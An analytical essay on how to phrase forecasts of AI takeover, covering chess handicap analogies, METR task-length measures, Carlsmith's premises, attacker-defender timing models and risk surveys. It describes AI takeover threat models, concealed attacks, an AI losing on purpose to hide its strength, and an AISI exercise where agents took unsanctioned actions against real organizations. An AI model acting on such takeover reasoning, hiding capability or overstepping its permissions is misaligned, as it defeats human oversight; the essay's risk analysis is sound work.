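Humans with a weaker AI are harder to beat than humans alone. A chess player who copies every move Stockfish suggests plays exactly as well as Stockfish. Similarly, defenders who know when to defer to their AI should do at least as well as the AI would alone, so the relevant gap is between the two AI systems. If the defenders' system is six months behind, the gap is six months of progress, even if both systems are far ahead of people. This reasoning fails if the weaker AI isn't actually trying to help the defenders. A forecaster who thinks current training methods give every advanced AI hostile aims will expect that failure and should say so in the forecast.

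A weaker AI might also be immune to tricks that work on people. One participant in the same discussion thought Leela's handicap play relied on people falling for tactical traps and would work less well against other programs. Kaufman answered that Leela did about equally well against humans and against programs trained to imitate humans of the same strength. He thought Leela's advantage was probably smaller against traditional chess programs but still clear.

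The third possible opponent is a rival AI of equal strength. Each AI should then win about half the time, but people might lose to both, or live safely while the two restrained each other. A forecast about rival AIs therefore has to define the outcome for humans separately.

### From the board to the world

Chess players see the whole board, but in a real conflict people might not know that an AI had begun to act against them, and the AI might not know what they had noticed. We can't infer from a chess rating which side this missing information would hurt more.

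Physical delay should help people, because an AI has to wait for factories, deliveries and experiments however fast it plans. The chess results show how much extra time can help the weaker side. But the humans in Jerusalem knew they were playing, and extra time is of little use to defenders who don't know they need it.

Resources are like a handicap in chess. People would start with the armies, the power stations and the data centers, but nobody knows whether that advantage is closer to an extra knight or two extra queens.

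Humanity would also get no rematch. Xiong lost more games than he won on his first day against Leela and came out ahead only after many more. He said his earlier practice against the queen-odds version had helped. He would have lost if only the first day had counted, which supports Yudkowsky and Soares's warning that humanity has to succeed on the first attempt. But the AI would be making its first attempt too. Leela lost a match to Navara, and its developers needed a new network, before it could reliably give top grandmasters a knight.

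Finally, real conflict has no fixed rules, and people who accept the chess comparison think this strengthens it. They argue that chess is about as restricted a setting as a clever player could face. Leela can make up for a missing rook even though it can't earn money, recruit helpers or invent a new piece, and an AI in the wider world would have many more ways to turn skill into resources. But the lack of fixed rules also gives the weaker side more options, such as cutting the power to a data center. Real conflict may also require skills in which the AI's lead is smaller or nonexistent.

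Current AI systems have so far had less of an advantage on broad tasks than on narrow ones. In 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, asked models to design new tests of AI ability. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, although their progress on tasks with checkable answers continued to be exponential. A superintelligence would presumably not have this weakness on broad tasks, but a forecaster can't assume that an AI far ahead at coding will be equally far ahead at strategy.

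### What evaluators can measure now

METR's task-length metric is the best-known measure of AI progress. METR first estimates how long a human expert needs for each of many tasks, mostly in software. It then fits an S-shaped curve to a model's results, as *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes, with the chance of success falling as tasks get longer. The headline figure is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. The mathematics resembles Elo's, with task length in place of an opponent's strength.

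If a forecast had used this number as its condition, for instance "if an AI system reaches 40 hours", nobody could have resolved it in the summer of 2026, because METR warned that figures above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. METR added much longer tasks in a November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that the best models now manage tasks of about a working week, and that this length doubles every 3.6 months. At that rate it grows tenfold in a year, so the new tasks may soon be too short as well.

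The estimates are also imprecise. For Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from early 2026, METR's estimate ranged from 5 to 66 hours, and Understanding AI quotes a METR researcher who called the measurement "extremely noisy". If task length doubles every 3.6 months, that range covers more than a year of progress. People using the same data could therefore disagree by a year about when a model had passed 40 hours.

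Results also depend on METR's methods. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) changed the set of tasks and measured many models again. Two months later, *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (METR, 2026) reported that correcting a statistical mistake had lowered recent models' figures by up to 20%. A condition in this unit should specify the version of the test and whether later corrections count. It may also need a substitute measure, since *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* suggests that METR may at some point stop maintaining the original form of the measure, and that many of its replacements wouldn't use human hours.

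Near-perfect reliability would be hard to measure, though a forecaster might prefer to require it because a takeover attempt that works half the time is a poor plan. In a January note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) calculates that finding the task length at which a model succeeds 99% of the time would take about 300 very different tasks in each range of lengths, and almost none of them could contain errors. If faulty tasks held every model's score to 98%, the 99% figure would be zero for all of them.

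Even a perfect version of the measure would not test an AI against opponents. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin quotes METR's researchers, who wrote that none of their original tasks involved other autonomous agents, few required careful use of limited resources, and very few punished mistakes. Much the same features separate a conflict from an exercise. Witkin concludes that the measure provides almost no evidence about whether AI poses existential risks. That goes too far, since an AI that can't finish a week of software work alone is unlikely to conquer anyone. But a high figure doesn't show that an AI could beat people who were trying to stop it.

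AI may also perform differently at work than on tests. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the length of real research tasks AI could complete inside OpenAI with 80% reliability grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart had implied. Forecasters should state whether a condition refers to test results or real work.

METR has also run a test closer to a direct contest between people and AI. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes how six AI models attempted a public competition to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR compared how much people and AI would each have to spend for the same improvement. It estimated, with great uncertainty, that people needed about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. The models were better value only for small budgets, with break-even points between $0 and $3,300.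 As in handicap chess, the side that did worse with little to spend caught up when both had more. The dollar figures are probably out of date because newer models have appeared, but the experiment had a named task, a named opponent and equal budgets.

Some measurements are of little use to outsiders, who can't check them. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's own AI, but that Anthropic removed most of the reasoning for that number from the public report. If a forecast depended on AI doubling the speed of research, its readers would have to take METR's word for whether the condition had been met.

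### A bad condition and a better one

The condition "if an AI system reaches 1,000 hours on METR's measure" is incomplete because it doesn't specify a version of the test, a level of reliability, a rule for overlapping ranges or an opponent. It is still better than "if AI becomes far smarter than us", which gives people no way to settle whether it has been met.

A forecaster who thinks that control of computer networks would decide a conflict could write this instead:

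> By the end of 2032, AI agents working without human help win at least 45 of 50 matches of network attack and defense against teams of five professional security engineers. The engineers may use any AI system that has been on public sale for at least a year. Each match lasts 72 hours on a network new to both sides, and each side may spend up to $100,000 on computing. Draws don't count as wins. An independent body publishes the rules beforehand and the results afterwards.

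The condition specifies the opponent (humans with weaker AI), the time limit and the resources. Winning 45 of 50 decisive matches corresponds to a gap of about 380 Elo points, though with so few matches the true gap could easily be from 225 to 540. That uncertainty doesn't affect how the forecast resolves, because the condition is stated as a number of wins, which anyone can count.

Using a contest as the condition has weaknesses. An AI that dominates computer networks might be bad at persuading people or running factories. The forecaster could reduce this problem by adding contests in other fields, but each one makes it less likely that somebody will hold them all. If nobody organizes a required contest, the condition fails and the forecast is void, even if a capable enough AI exists. A hostile AI might also lose on purpose to hide its strength.

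She can also give probabilities for several gaps, as in the chess table. She might put the chance of an AI takeover within ten years of the contest at 1% if the agents win 25 matches, 5% if they win 45 and 15% if they win all 50. If she gives 15% in all three cases, her forecast doesn't depend on the size of the AI's lead in this contest, and she should choose a different contest.

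## Stating how the AI is deployed

A forecast that AI would win has to state how people have deployed the AI. Even an AI that can beat professional engineers in a contest could do little harm as a single copy on a computer with no network connection, because it still needs access to something worth controlling. A million copies of the same program with internet access and money to spend could do far more.

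| Deployment fact | What the forecast might state |
|---|---|
| Number of copies | At least 1 million copies run at once |
| Networks | Every copy can use the open internet |
| Money and laboratories | The copies control at least $1 billion and can order laboratory experiments |
| Autonomy | People review the work once a week at most |
| Developers | At least three companies run systems of this strength |
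| Time before anyone reacts | Operators take at least three days to notice unauthorized activity |

Minimums work better than exact figures here, because a forecast that required exactly 1 million copies would almost certainly end up void.

A forecaster who doesn't know how companies will deploy a future system can forecast the outcome under each deployment and weight each forecast by how likely that deployment is. She might put AI takeover by 2050 at 1% if companies keep their systems off the open internet and check what the systems do, and at 10% if companies let them act freely. If she thinks there is a 70% chance that companies let them act freely, her overall forecast is 0.3 × 1% + 0.7 × 10%, or 7.3%. Someone who shares both conditional forecasts but puts the chance of free deployment at only 20% arrives at 2.8%. Making each p(doom) conditional on what people do, as Yudkowsky demands,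 would show that the two disagree only about what companies will do.

### An argument from numbers

Most arguments for AI victory rely on superior intelligence. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argues in his 2022 Cold Takes blog post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that AI systems no more capable than people could win by outnumbering them. He defines defeat as AI killing, enslaving or forcibly containing everyone. He leaves aside why AI systems would attack and asks readers to suppose that they work together to overthrow humanity.

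His estimate of the numbers depends on training an AI system taking far more computing than running it. He adapts figures from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra to a case in which human-level AI arrives around 2036. Training the system takes about 10^30 operations, and running one copy takes about 10^14 operations a second. The computing used for training could therefore run the system for

10^30 / 10^14 = 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years.

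That is enough for several hundred million copies to work for a year each, which is more than 1,000 times the staff of Intel or Google and 5–10% of the world's working-age population. Karnofsky expects the copies to earn money, rent more computers and find ways to run more copies on the same machines, so their number could quickly reach billions.

The result is a total amount of work, and the number of copies that can run at once depends on the hardware. Computers that took a year to train the system could run about 300 million copies, and computers that took 100 days could run about 1.2 billion. The number depends equally on how much compute each copy needs. Cotra's central estimate of that compute is ten times Karnofsky's figure, which by itself would cut 300 million copies to 30 million, although he says that using all of her central assumptions would give more copies than his own estimate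 does.

Karnofsky accepts that people could make things harder for the AIs by switching off the servers, but he thinks a large population of AIs would probably still find somewhere safe from shutdown, with help from human allies. Some might object that rival companies and governments would keep one another's systems in check. He answers that this wouldn't protect people if the AIs cooperated across company lines. He thinks the important comparison is between the total number and resources of AIs and those of humans.

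That answer depends heavily on the AI systems cooperating, which he has assumed from the start. Someone could accept all his arithmetic and still give a low probability of defeat because they doubt that systems from competing developers would cooperate. A forecast based on his argument should state whether the systems do.

Karnofsky also considers a world in which people deliberately run very few human-level AIs. He thinks this would be dangerous too, because any AI that got loose and started copying itself would have plenty of spare computing power available. If he is right, a forecast should be conditioned on how much computing power an AI could obtain without permission, rather than on how many copies a company chooses to run.

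Extra copies of an AI also help less with some tasks than with others. They share the same blind spots, and they don't make an experiment finish sooner. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, points out that developing some technologies takes laboratories, workers and physical experiments, so it could take an AI substantial time. The forecast should therefore state the AI's access to laboratories as well as the number of copies.

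### Carlsmith's six premises

Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher who wrote the report while working at Open Philanthropy, made the most explicit attempt so far to turn the general worry into a forecast. He set a deadline of 2070 because he wanted to keep in mind that he and many of his readers, or their children, should expect to live to see the claims confirmed or refuted. He then divided the claim into six premises and gave each a probability on the assumption that all the earlier ones are true:

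1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science or strategy, and that make plans with a good understanding of what power would do for them (65%).
2. People have strong incentives to build such systems (80%).
3. It is much harder to build systems that wouldn't seek power in unintended ways once deployed than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy (40%).
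4. Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage in 2021 dollars (65%).
5. This power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power (40%).
6. The loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys most of the value humanity's future could have had (95%).

Multiplying the six probabilities gives about 5%. In May 2022, a year after he released the report, Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10%. He added only the new total to the report, so readers can't tell which premises he changed his mind about.

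Anyone can also derive conditional forecasts from his numbers. If people can build these systems by 2070, the original estimate rises from 5% to 8%. It rises further as more premises turn out to be true, and he would revise it by amounts he had committed to in advance.

Deployment matters mainly for premises 3 and 4. Carlsmith judges a system by how it would behave in the situations it actually meets, so the same system could be safe under close monitoring and dangerous without it. But he doesn't specify how many copies are running, how autonomous they are or what network access they have. His 65% for premise 4 is an average over every deployment he considers possible, so someone who expects much stricter or looser deployment can't adjust it without guessing what he assumed.

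He doesn't think his premises are precise enough for a prediction market. When he tried low and high probabilities for each one, the product ranged from about 1% to 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. Outsiders could most easily check the $1 trillion threshold, which he equates with about six Hurricane Katrinas. No observation could settle premise 6, which is a judgment about what makes the future valuable.

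### Where the superforecasters disagree

In May 2023, superforecasters working with the company Good Judgment gave probabilities for the same six premises in a project Open Philanthropy funded. The last two columns of the table multiply the probabilities of the premises that remain once a given premise and all earlier ones have come true.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters | Risk of catastrophe once it holds, Carlsmith | Risk of catastrophe once it holds, superforecasters |
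|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Such AI is feasible | 65% | 80% | 8% | 0.3% |
| 2. Strong incentives to build it | 80% | 90% | 10% | 0.3% |
| 3. Safe versions are much harder to build | 40% | 58% | 25% | 0.5% |
| 4. Over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% | 38% | 2% |
| 5. Humanity loses power for good | 40% | 5% | 95% | 40% |
| 6. The loss is a catastrophe | 95% | 40% | – | – |

The superforecasters' figures imply a 42% chance that premises 1 to 3 all hold, compared with 21% on Carlsmith's. If he had adopted their numbers for those three premises and kept his own for the rest, his overall estimate would have doubled to 10%.

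Carlsmith and the superforecasters disagree about what happens after deployment, most of all on premise 5, where his probability is eight times theirs. If power-seeking AI systems had just done $1 trillion of damage, Carlsmith would put the chance of existential catastrophe by 2070 at 38%, and the superforecasters would put it at about 2%. He thinks the world might respond effectively at that point but is far from sure that it would. Replacing only his figure for premise 5 with theirs would cut his original total to 0.6%. To narrow the dispute, the two sides would need to examine how far the systems would have spread by the time they did that damage and how quickly anyone could stop them.

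The gap on premise 6 is of a different kind. The superforecasters put only a 40% probability on the permanent loss of human power being a catastrophe. They may expect AI to run the world reasonably well, or they may have defined catastrophe differently. Without this premise, the forecast covers only disempowerment, and its probability is 5.4% on Carlsmith's numbers and 0.5% on the superforecasters'.

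The superforecasters' combined answer for all six premises was 1%, which is five times the product of their answers for the individual premises. This can happen when people who give high answers for one premise also give high answers for the others. If one person says 90% for both of two premises and another says 10% for both, the average for each premise is 50%, and multiplying the averages gives 25%. But multiplying each person's answers first gives 81% and 1%, which average 41%. The superforecasters' figures in the last column are therefore probably too low, although not by nearly enough to close the gap.

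On a separate question, they gave a 40% chance of AGI by 2070 and, if it arrives by then, a 6% chance of an existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200. Their 1% for the six premises rises to only about 1.3% if premise 1 holds. The same forecasters could hold both views, because the separate question covers 130 more years and may concern a more capable kind of AI.

Carlsmith moved only a little toward the superforecasters. Their written arguments hadn't persuaded him much, and he was unsure how far to trust their record on questions about the distant future. He had also already taken into account that many thoughtful people put the risk lower than he did.

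### Whether multiplying lowers the answer

Yudkowsky calls one common error the "multiple-stage fallacy". Someone divides a claim into many steps, gives each a moderate probability, multiplies them and gets a low probability, whatever the claim is. A person who never gives a step more than 90% can't get more than about 53% for a claim with six steps, or 28% for one with twelve, even if the claim is certainly true.

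One difficulty is that people struggle to imagine the earlier premises having come true. The probability for premise 5, that AI permanently takes power from humanity, is conditional on AI having already done $1 trillion of damage. People in that world have already failed to respond well enough to earlier warnings. Someone who answers with today's world in mind, where a permanent takeover may seem very unlikely, will give too low a number.

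A chain of premises can also leave out other routes to the same outcome. Carlsmith agrees that this makes the product of his premises' probabilities a lower bound, even for catastrophes caused by AI systems seeking power. For example, companies might deploy such systems out of curiosity, without strong incentives. He would add a percentage point or two for these cases. Nate Soares thought it might be more natural to treat the risk as having many separate routes. If three independent routes each had a 5% chance of ending in catastrophe, the total risk would be about 14%.

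Carlsmith's main reply is that leaving the steps out has its own bias. In the discussion of his *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, he wrote that people who guess the final probability directly, without dividing up the claim, can overlook how many things have to be true at once. He therefore didn't think giving up on dividing claims into steps was a solution.

He also rewrote the argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He then restated both versions in terms of avoiding catastrophe and got matching results. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because he deliberately made his numbers consistent across the versions and admits that he was used to thinking in terms of the original six premises. A better test would randomly assign people to versions with three, six or twelve premises and compare their final probabilities. If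 those probabilities fell steadily as the number of premises rose, the number of premises would be affecting the answer.

His reply is right about the method, but it doesn't show that the 5% estimate was free of the bias. The objection also doesn't show how far the estimate should rise. The premises can help a forecaster revise her view later even if their product is wrong, because she can see which premise is affected by new evidence.

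### Four ways to survive

The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, divide the claim by the ways it could fail. They describe four routes by which humanity could survive:

- **Technical plateau:** scientific barriers keep AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- **Alignment:** extremely powerful AI systems have goals that keep them from destroying humanity.
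- **Oversight:** people can reliably detect and disable any system that has the goal of destroying humanity.

AI destroys humanity only if all four fail. Cappelen and colleagues estimate the chance that each fails, assuming that the ones before it have failed, and multiply. If each route has a 10% chance of success, the chance of destruction is 0.9^4, or 66%. At 50% each it is 6%, and at 90% each it is 0.01%. They consider the last set of numbers far too optimistic, and think the risk is at least 5%. (They write that the optimist in this example rates survival 6,561 times as likely as the pessimist does. That is the ratio between their chances of destruction. Their chances of survival are 99.99% and 34%, a ratio of about three.)

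This arithmetic is the same as Carlsmith's, so the complaint about multiplying applies here too. A fifth route with a 50% chance of success would halve every risk estimate. Cappelen and colleagues add a demand on skeptics, because anyone who calls AI takeover speculative is relying on at least one of the four routes, and these may be speculative as well. For instance, someone who gives an 80% chance that at least one of the two plateaus happens must also give more than a 75% chance that alignment or oversight succeeds if neither does, to keep the risk below 5%.

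However, they look ahead "a few thousand years", which makes every route seem less reliable than it would in a forecast for 2070. A ban would have to last for millennia, and they note that doubts about whether large language models can become AGI may matter less over that long. Someone forecasting for 2070 could reasonably give both plateaus much more weight.

The period matters most for oversight. Cappelen and colleagues argue that every safeguard has weak points, such as a human supervisor who misses something, and that small risks accumulate. If oversight had a 0.1% chance of failing disastrously each year, the chance of at least one such failure would be 95% over 3,000 years but 5% over 50 years. To have a 90% chance of lasting 3,000 years, oversight could fail no more often than about once in 28,000 years. Their case against oversight is therefore strong for the period they chose, but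 much weaker for the next 50 years. They add that AI will keep getting more powerful, so the yearly risk might rise, which is a better reason for concern about 2070.

The number of developers also matters. Cappelen and colleagues consider a world in which several hostile AIs never destroy humanity because they are in a stable conflict with one another, but they doubt that the balance would last for thousands of years. Karnofsky instead assumes that the AIs cooperate.

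### What AI agents did with an open connection

Some evidence about deployment now comes from tests. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a cybersecurity exercise 122 times with seven AI models. It gave them access to the open internet and switched off the developers' misuse filters. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organizations in 10 of the runs, but AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

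The results varied greatly by model. Such actions occurred in nine of the 43 runs with Anthropic's Mythos 5, one of the 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and none of the 44 with the other five models. A forecast that specified only "an AI with internet access" would apply equally to all seven.

The runs were not independent, so 10 out of 122 does not mean an 8% chance per run. Most of the actions belonged to one sustained line of activity by a single agent, and later agents found and used material that an earlier one had left for them. This supports including the number of copies in a forecast, since a hundred agents that can leave things for one another may behave differently from one agent tested a hundred times.

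AISI says its setup choices enabled the behavior to some degree. It points to the open internet, the missing filters, and tasks that were very hard or, because of a mistake in the instructions, seemed impossible to complete within the rules. But agents also broke the rules in some runs where they had the instructions they needed. Nobody had explicitly told them to avoid such actions, and AISI can't yet say how much the agents believed they were in a fictional test.

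AISI doesn't report matching runs with the internet closed or the filters on, so nobody can calculate from this exercise how much either condition contributed. Closing the connection would have stopped the agents from reaching outsiders, but it's harder to say whether they would have tried. An experimenter could find out by giving the same models the same tasks with simulated outsiders and changing one condition at a time.

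The exercise does provide one figure for the time before anyone reacts. The unsanctioned activity began on July 25, and AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on the morning of July 28. The team then stopped all the runs within an hour, so almost all of the delay came before they noticed the traffic.

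## Stating how prepared the defenders are

AISI's security team took three days to notice its agents' activity. That would be fast enough if the agents needed a month to do serious harm, but far too slow if they needed only a day. A forecast that AI would win therefore depends on both how long the AI needs to win and how long the defenders need to detect and stop the attempt.

### Two clocks

Imagine two clocks that start when the AI begins its attempt. One runs until the AI has won, and the other until the defenders have stopped it. Suppose each side has a constant hazard rate, *a* for the attacker and *d* for the defenders, so that the attacker needs 1/*a* months on average and the defenders need 1/*d*. Whenever the first side finishes, the chance that it is the attacker is the attacker's share of the combined rate:

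P(attacker finishes first) = *a* / (*a* + *d*).

If the attacker needs 24 months on average and the defenders need 12, the attacker's chance of winning is (1/24) / (1/24 + 1/12), or 1/3. If the defenders cut their average to 6 months, the attacker's chance falls to 1/5. With no defenders, *d* is zero and the attacker is certain to win eventually.

A deadline of *T* months multiplies the result by the chance that at least one side has finished by then, which is 1 − e^(−(*a*+*d*)*T*). The table gives the attacker's chances if the attacker needs 24 months on average to finish.

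| Defenders' average time | AI wins within 1 year | AI wins within 10 years | AI ever wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defenders | 39% | 99% | 100% |
| 12 months | 26% | 33% | 33% |
| 6 months | 18% | 20% | 20% |

AI would eventually win if the world never responded, but the same AI would lose two times out of three to defenders who need a year to respond. A claim that AI would "eventually" win may therefore describe only the top row, which is little evidence of how a contest would go.

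The formula covers only a single attempt. An attacker who can try again after each failure, with a 1/3 chance each time, has a 98% chance of winning at least once in ten attempts. To keep the total risk over ten attempts below 10%, the defenders would have to hold the attacker's chance to about 1% per attempt, by stopping each one in about eight days on average. People would probably learn from the early attempts, and the AI might too. A forecaster who expects AI to win by trying repeatedly should say how many attempts she expects.

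### When the defenders start late

Assuming constant rates is convenient but probably wrong. It implies that an attack that has run for two years is no closer to success than one that began this morning, whereas a real attacker would accumulate money, computers and allies.

The averages also leave out how much the times vary. If the attacker always needs 24 months and the defenders always need 12, the defenders win every time. If only the attacker's time is fixed, and the defenders' time varies as before, the attacker wins 14% of the time. The same two averages can therefore give the attacker a 33%, 14% or 0% chance of winning, so a forecaster should state a range of times for each side.

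Hidden attacks are a bigger problem, because the defenders can't respond to something they haven't noticed. Suppose an attacker leaves no visible trace for the first *h* months, and the defenders' clock starts only after that. Then

P(attacker wins) = 1 − e^(−*ah*) × *d* / (*a* + *d*).

| Months before the defenders' clock starts | Defenders then need 12 months on average | Defenders then need 6 months on average |
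|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 20% |
| 6 | 48% | 38% |
| 12 | 60% | 51% |
| 24 | 75% | 71% |

A year of concealment raises the attacker's chance of winning from 33% to 60%. Halving the response time lowers it only to 51%, while noticing the attack immediately lowers it back to 33%. If the attacker could hide until it had won, the speed of the response wouldn't matter.

Britain had a similar problem with COVID-19. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) notes that an influenza pandemic was at the top of the country's risk register from 2008 to 2020. Planners had prepared for a pandemic but hadn't anticipated that people without symptoms would spread the disease.

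### What preparedness consists of

"Humanity is prepared" is as vague a condition as "AI is smarter than us". Mengesha and colleagues make preparedness more specific by starting from an incident, such as an unreleased AI model copying itself onto rented cloud computers. They ask who would detect it today, which agency would be in charge, whom that agency should consult, and what legal powers it would need to stop the model. Outsiders can check most of the answers before an incident happens.

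One paper lists 65 government capabilities, each pairing an action with a target, such as containing a deployed AI system. In a pilot, 13 of these were rated against four kinds of scenario: loss of control over AI, extreme concentration of power, AI-assisted biological attacks and AI-assisted cyberattacks. Existing institutions could already handle parts of the biological and cyber scenarios. They were much less ready for loss of control, where some scenarios required 12 of the 13 capabilities, with no substitute for any of those 12.

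If a response needs 12 things to work and each has an independent 95% chance of working, the whole response has a 54% chance. At 99% each, the chance is 89%. The complaint about multiplying Carlsmith's premises therefore applies to the defence too. A forecaster who divides only one side's path into steps will probably favor the other side without meaning to.

The pilot is too small to show that loss of control requires 12 capabilities. The researchers assigned the ratings themselves, with at most two people rating each capability, and they call the numbers illustrative.

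Mengesha and colleagues also doubt that governments should rely on forecasts. They argue that experts' timelines for AI differ by orders of magnitude, and that officials can work out what a response would require without knowing how likely the crisis is. They are right that officials don't need a probability to decide which agency could order a cloud company to shut down a server. But to estimate how much having a response ready would lower the risk, we need forecasts both with and without it.

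### Biological risk with and without safeguards

The Forecasting Research Institute collected forecasts of this kind in 2025, for epidemics that people might cause with the help of AI. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports answers from 22 leading generalist forecasters and 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, 27 of whom had experience in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. The institute asked for the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and then for that chance under 13 scenarios of what language models could do.

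| Condition | Median expert's risk for the year |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a test about troubleshooting experiments | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

Under the safeguards, AI companies would keep their leading models private and protect them against "jailbreaks", which are tricks that get a model to ignore its restrictions. Major economies would also require companies that sell synthetic DNA and RNA to screen their customers and orders. In the influenza scenario, AI raised the risk by 0.95 percentage points, and the safeguards removed 0.85 points, almost nine-tenths of that increase. A forecast that specified the AI's ability but not whether the safeguards were in place could mean a risk of 1.25% or 0.4%.

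These safeguards work mostly by preventing attacks, so in the two-clock model they slow the attacker or reduce the number of attempts. A system that detected new viruses early would instead speed up the defenders. Forecasters should say which kind of defence they assume, because an attacker who gets past the preventive safeguards may face no further defence.

The study also shows how a stated condition tells people when to revise a forecast. Most participants expected that AI wouldn't match the virologists until after 2030. The institute and the biosecurity group SecureBio then found that OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025. Someone who had adopted the median expert's numbers should have moved from 0.3% toward 1.5%, a fivefold increase. The numbers also indicate how surprising the news was. If the risk is 1.5% when AI passes the test, an overall risk of 0.3% leaves at most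 a 20% chance that it passes, since 20% of 1.5% is 0.3%. (This holds exactly for one person's forecasts and only roughly for medians.)

The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* concerns a mid-2025 randomized trial, run by the organization Active Site, of how access to language models affected people's laboratory skills. The trial gave better evidence than the written test of whether AI can help someone carry out experiments. After seeing the results, most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the likelihood of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, although the written test had given reason to raise them. They expected an outbreak to be about twice as likely if a future trial found a fivefold improvement.

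These forecasts don't measure the chance that AI defeats humanity, because people cause the epidemic in them and 100,000 deaths is far from defeat. The safeguards might also do much less against an AI that didn't need to trick another model or order DNA from a company that follows the law.

### The MIT study and its 10%

A second study varied the defence across a much wider range of dangers, but two news outlets each reduced its results to a single number. NDTV reported that more than 270 experts saw a 10% chance of catastrophic harm from AI within five years if nobody introduced more safeguards. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) gave a one-in-five chance of AI gaining dangerous weapons capabilities or causing mass harm. The study included no question about the overall chance of an AI catastrophe.

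Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries for the MIT AI Risk Initiative. The survey ran in three rounds from September to November 2025. Between rounds, the experts saw one another's ratings and reasons and could change their answers. The survey covered 24 risks, and experts rated only those they knew about. For each one, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The highest level, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or damage on a similar scale to such things as democracy or privacy.

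The experts did this once for "business as usual", in which nobody adds safeguards specific to AI, and once for "pragmatic mitigations", in which governments and organizations make cost-effective efforts.

| Risk | Catastrophe by 2030, business as usual | Catastrophe by 2030, pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design | 21.5% | 12% |
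| People using AI for weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI with aims that conflict with human ones | About 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

The 10% in the news was a reference line, and under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks were each above it. Saeri and colleagues warn that they did not estimate the chance of at least one catastrophe. That chance must be at least as high as the chance of the most likely single catastrophe, so the panel's answers suggest at least 21.5%, though the comparison is complicated because different experts rated different risks. If the 18 risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the combined chance would be 85%. The true combined figure is probably well below 85% because the risks overlap a great deal. For example, an AI that helped someone build a biological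 weapon could count under two headings.

The outcome is also much milder than defeat. A cyberattack that cost $100 billion and killed nobody would count. Carlsmith's threshold for damage by power-seeking AI was ten times as high. Saeri and colleagues note that in earlier forecasting tournaments, where a catastrophe required around 800 million deaths, the estimates for 2030 were between 0.01% and 0.35%.

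The difference between the study's two columns shows how much the experts thought moderate efforts would reduce each risk. They expected the first risk to fall by a little less than half and the last by more than half, but all 24 risks stayed at 5% or more. This is less hopeful than the biological study's result, where safeguards removed most of the risk that AI had added.

Part of the reason may be that the biological study named its safeguards. Saeri and colleagues kept their description of "pragmatic mitigations" short because they feared that details such as a share of national income would bias the answers. They acknowledge that experts may have imagined different policies. Because nobody knows what policy the 12% refers to, no government could adopt it and no one could later decide whether the condition had held. The experts were also specialists in AI risk, some of whom had volunteered,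 and the researchers say these experts may be more worried than their colleagues.

### Whether defence improves too

All these forecasts either include human attackers or cover harms well short of defeat. Arguments about a superior AI attacking a prepared world are much more speculative. Many concern *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025. In one of its two endings, an AI called Consensus-1 spends about three months covering prairies and icecaps with factories. In mid-2030 it releases a dozen biological weapons that infect almost everyone without symptoms, then triggers them with a chemical spray. Most people die within hours, and drones kill nearly all the rest.

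Vitalik Buterin (2025), in *My response to AI 2027*, accepts for the sake of argument that superhuman AI arrives on AI 2027's timeline and is hostile. He objects that the scenario gives the leading AI enormous new powers while everyone else's defences barely improve, although medicine in the same scenario has cured cancer and even aging by 2029. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover the wilderness with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can fit buildings with sensors, lamps and air filters.

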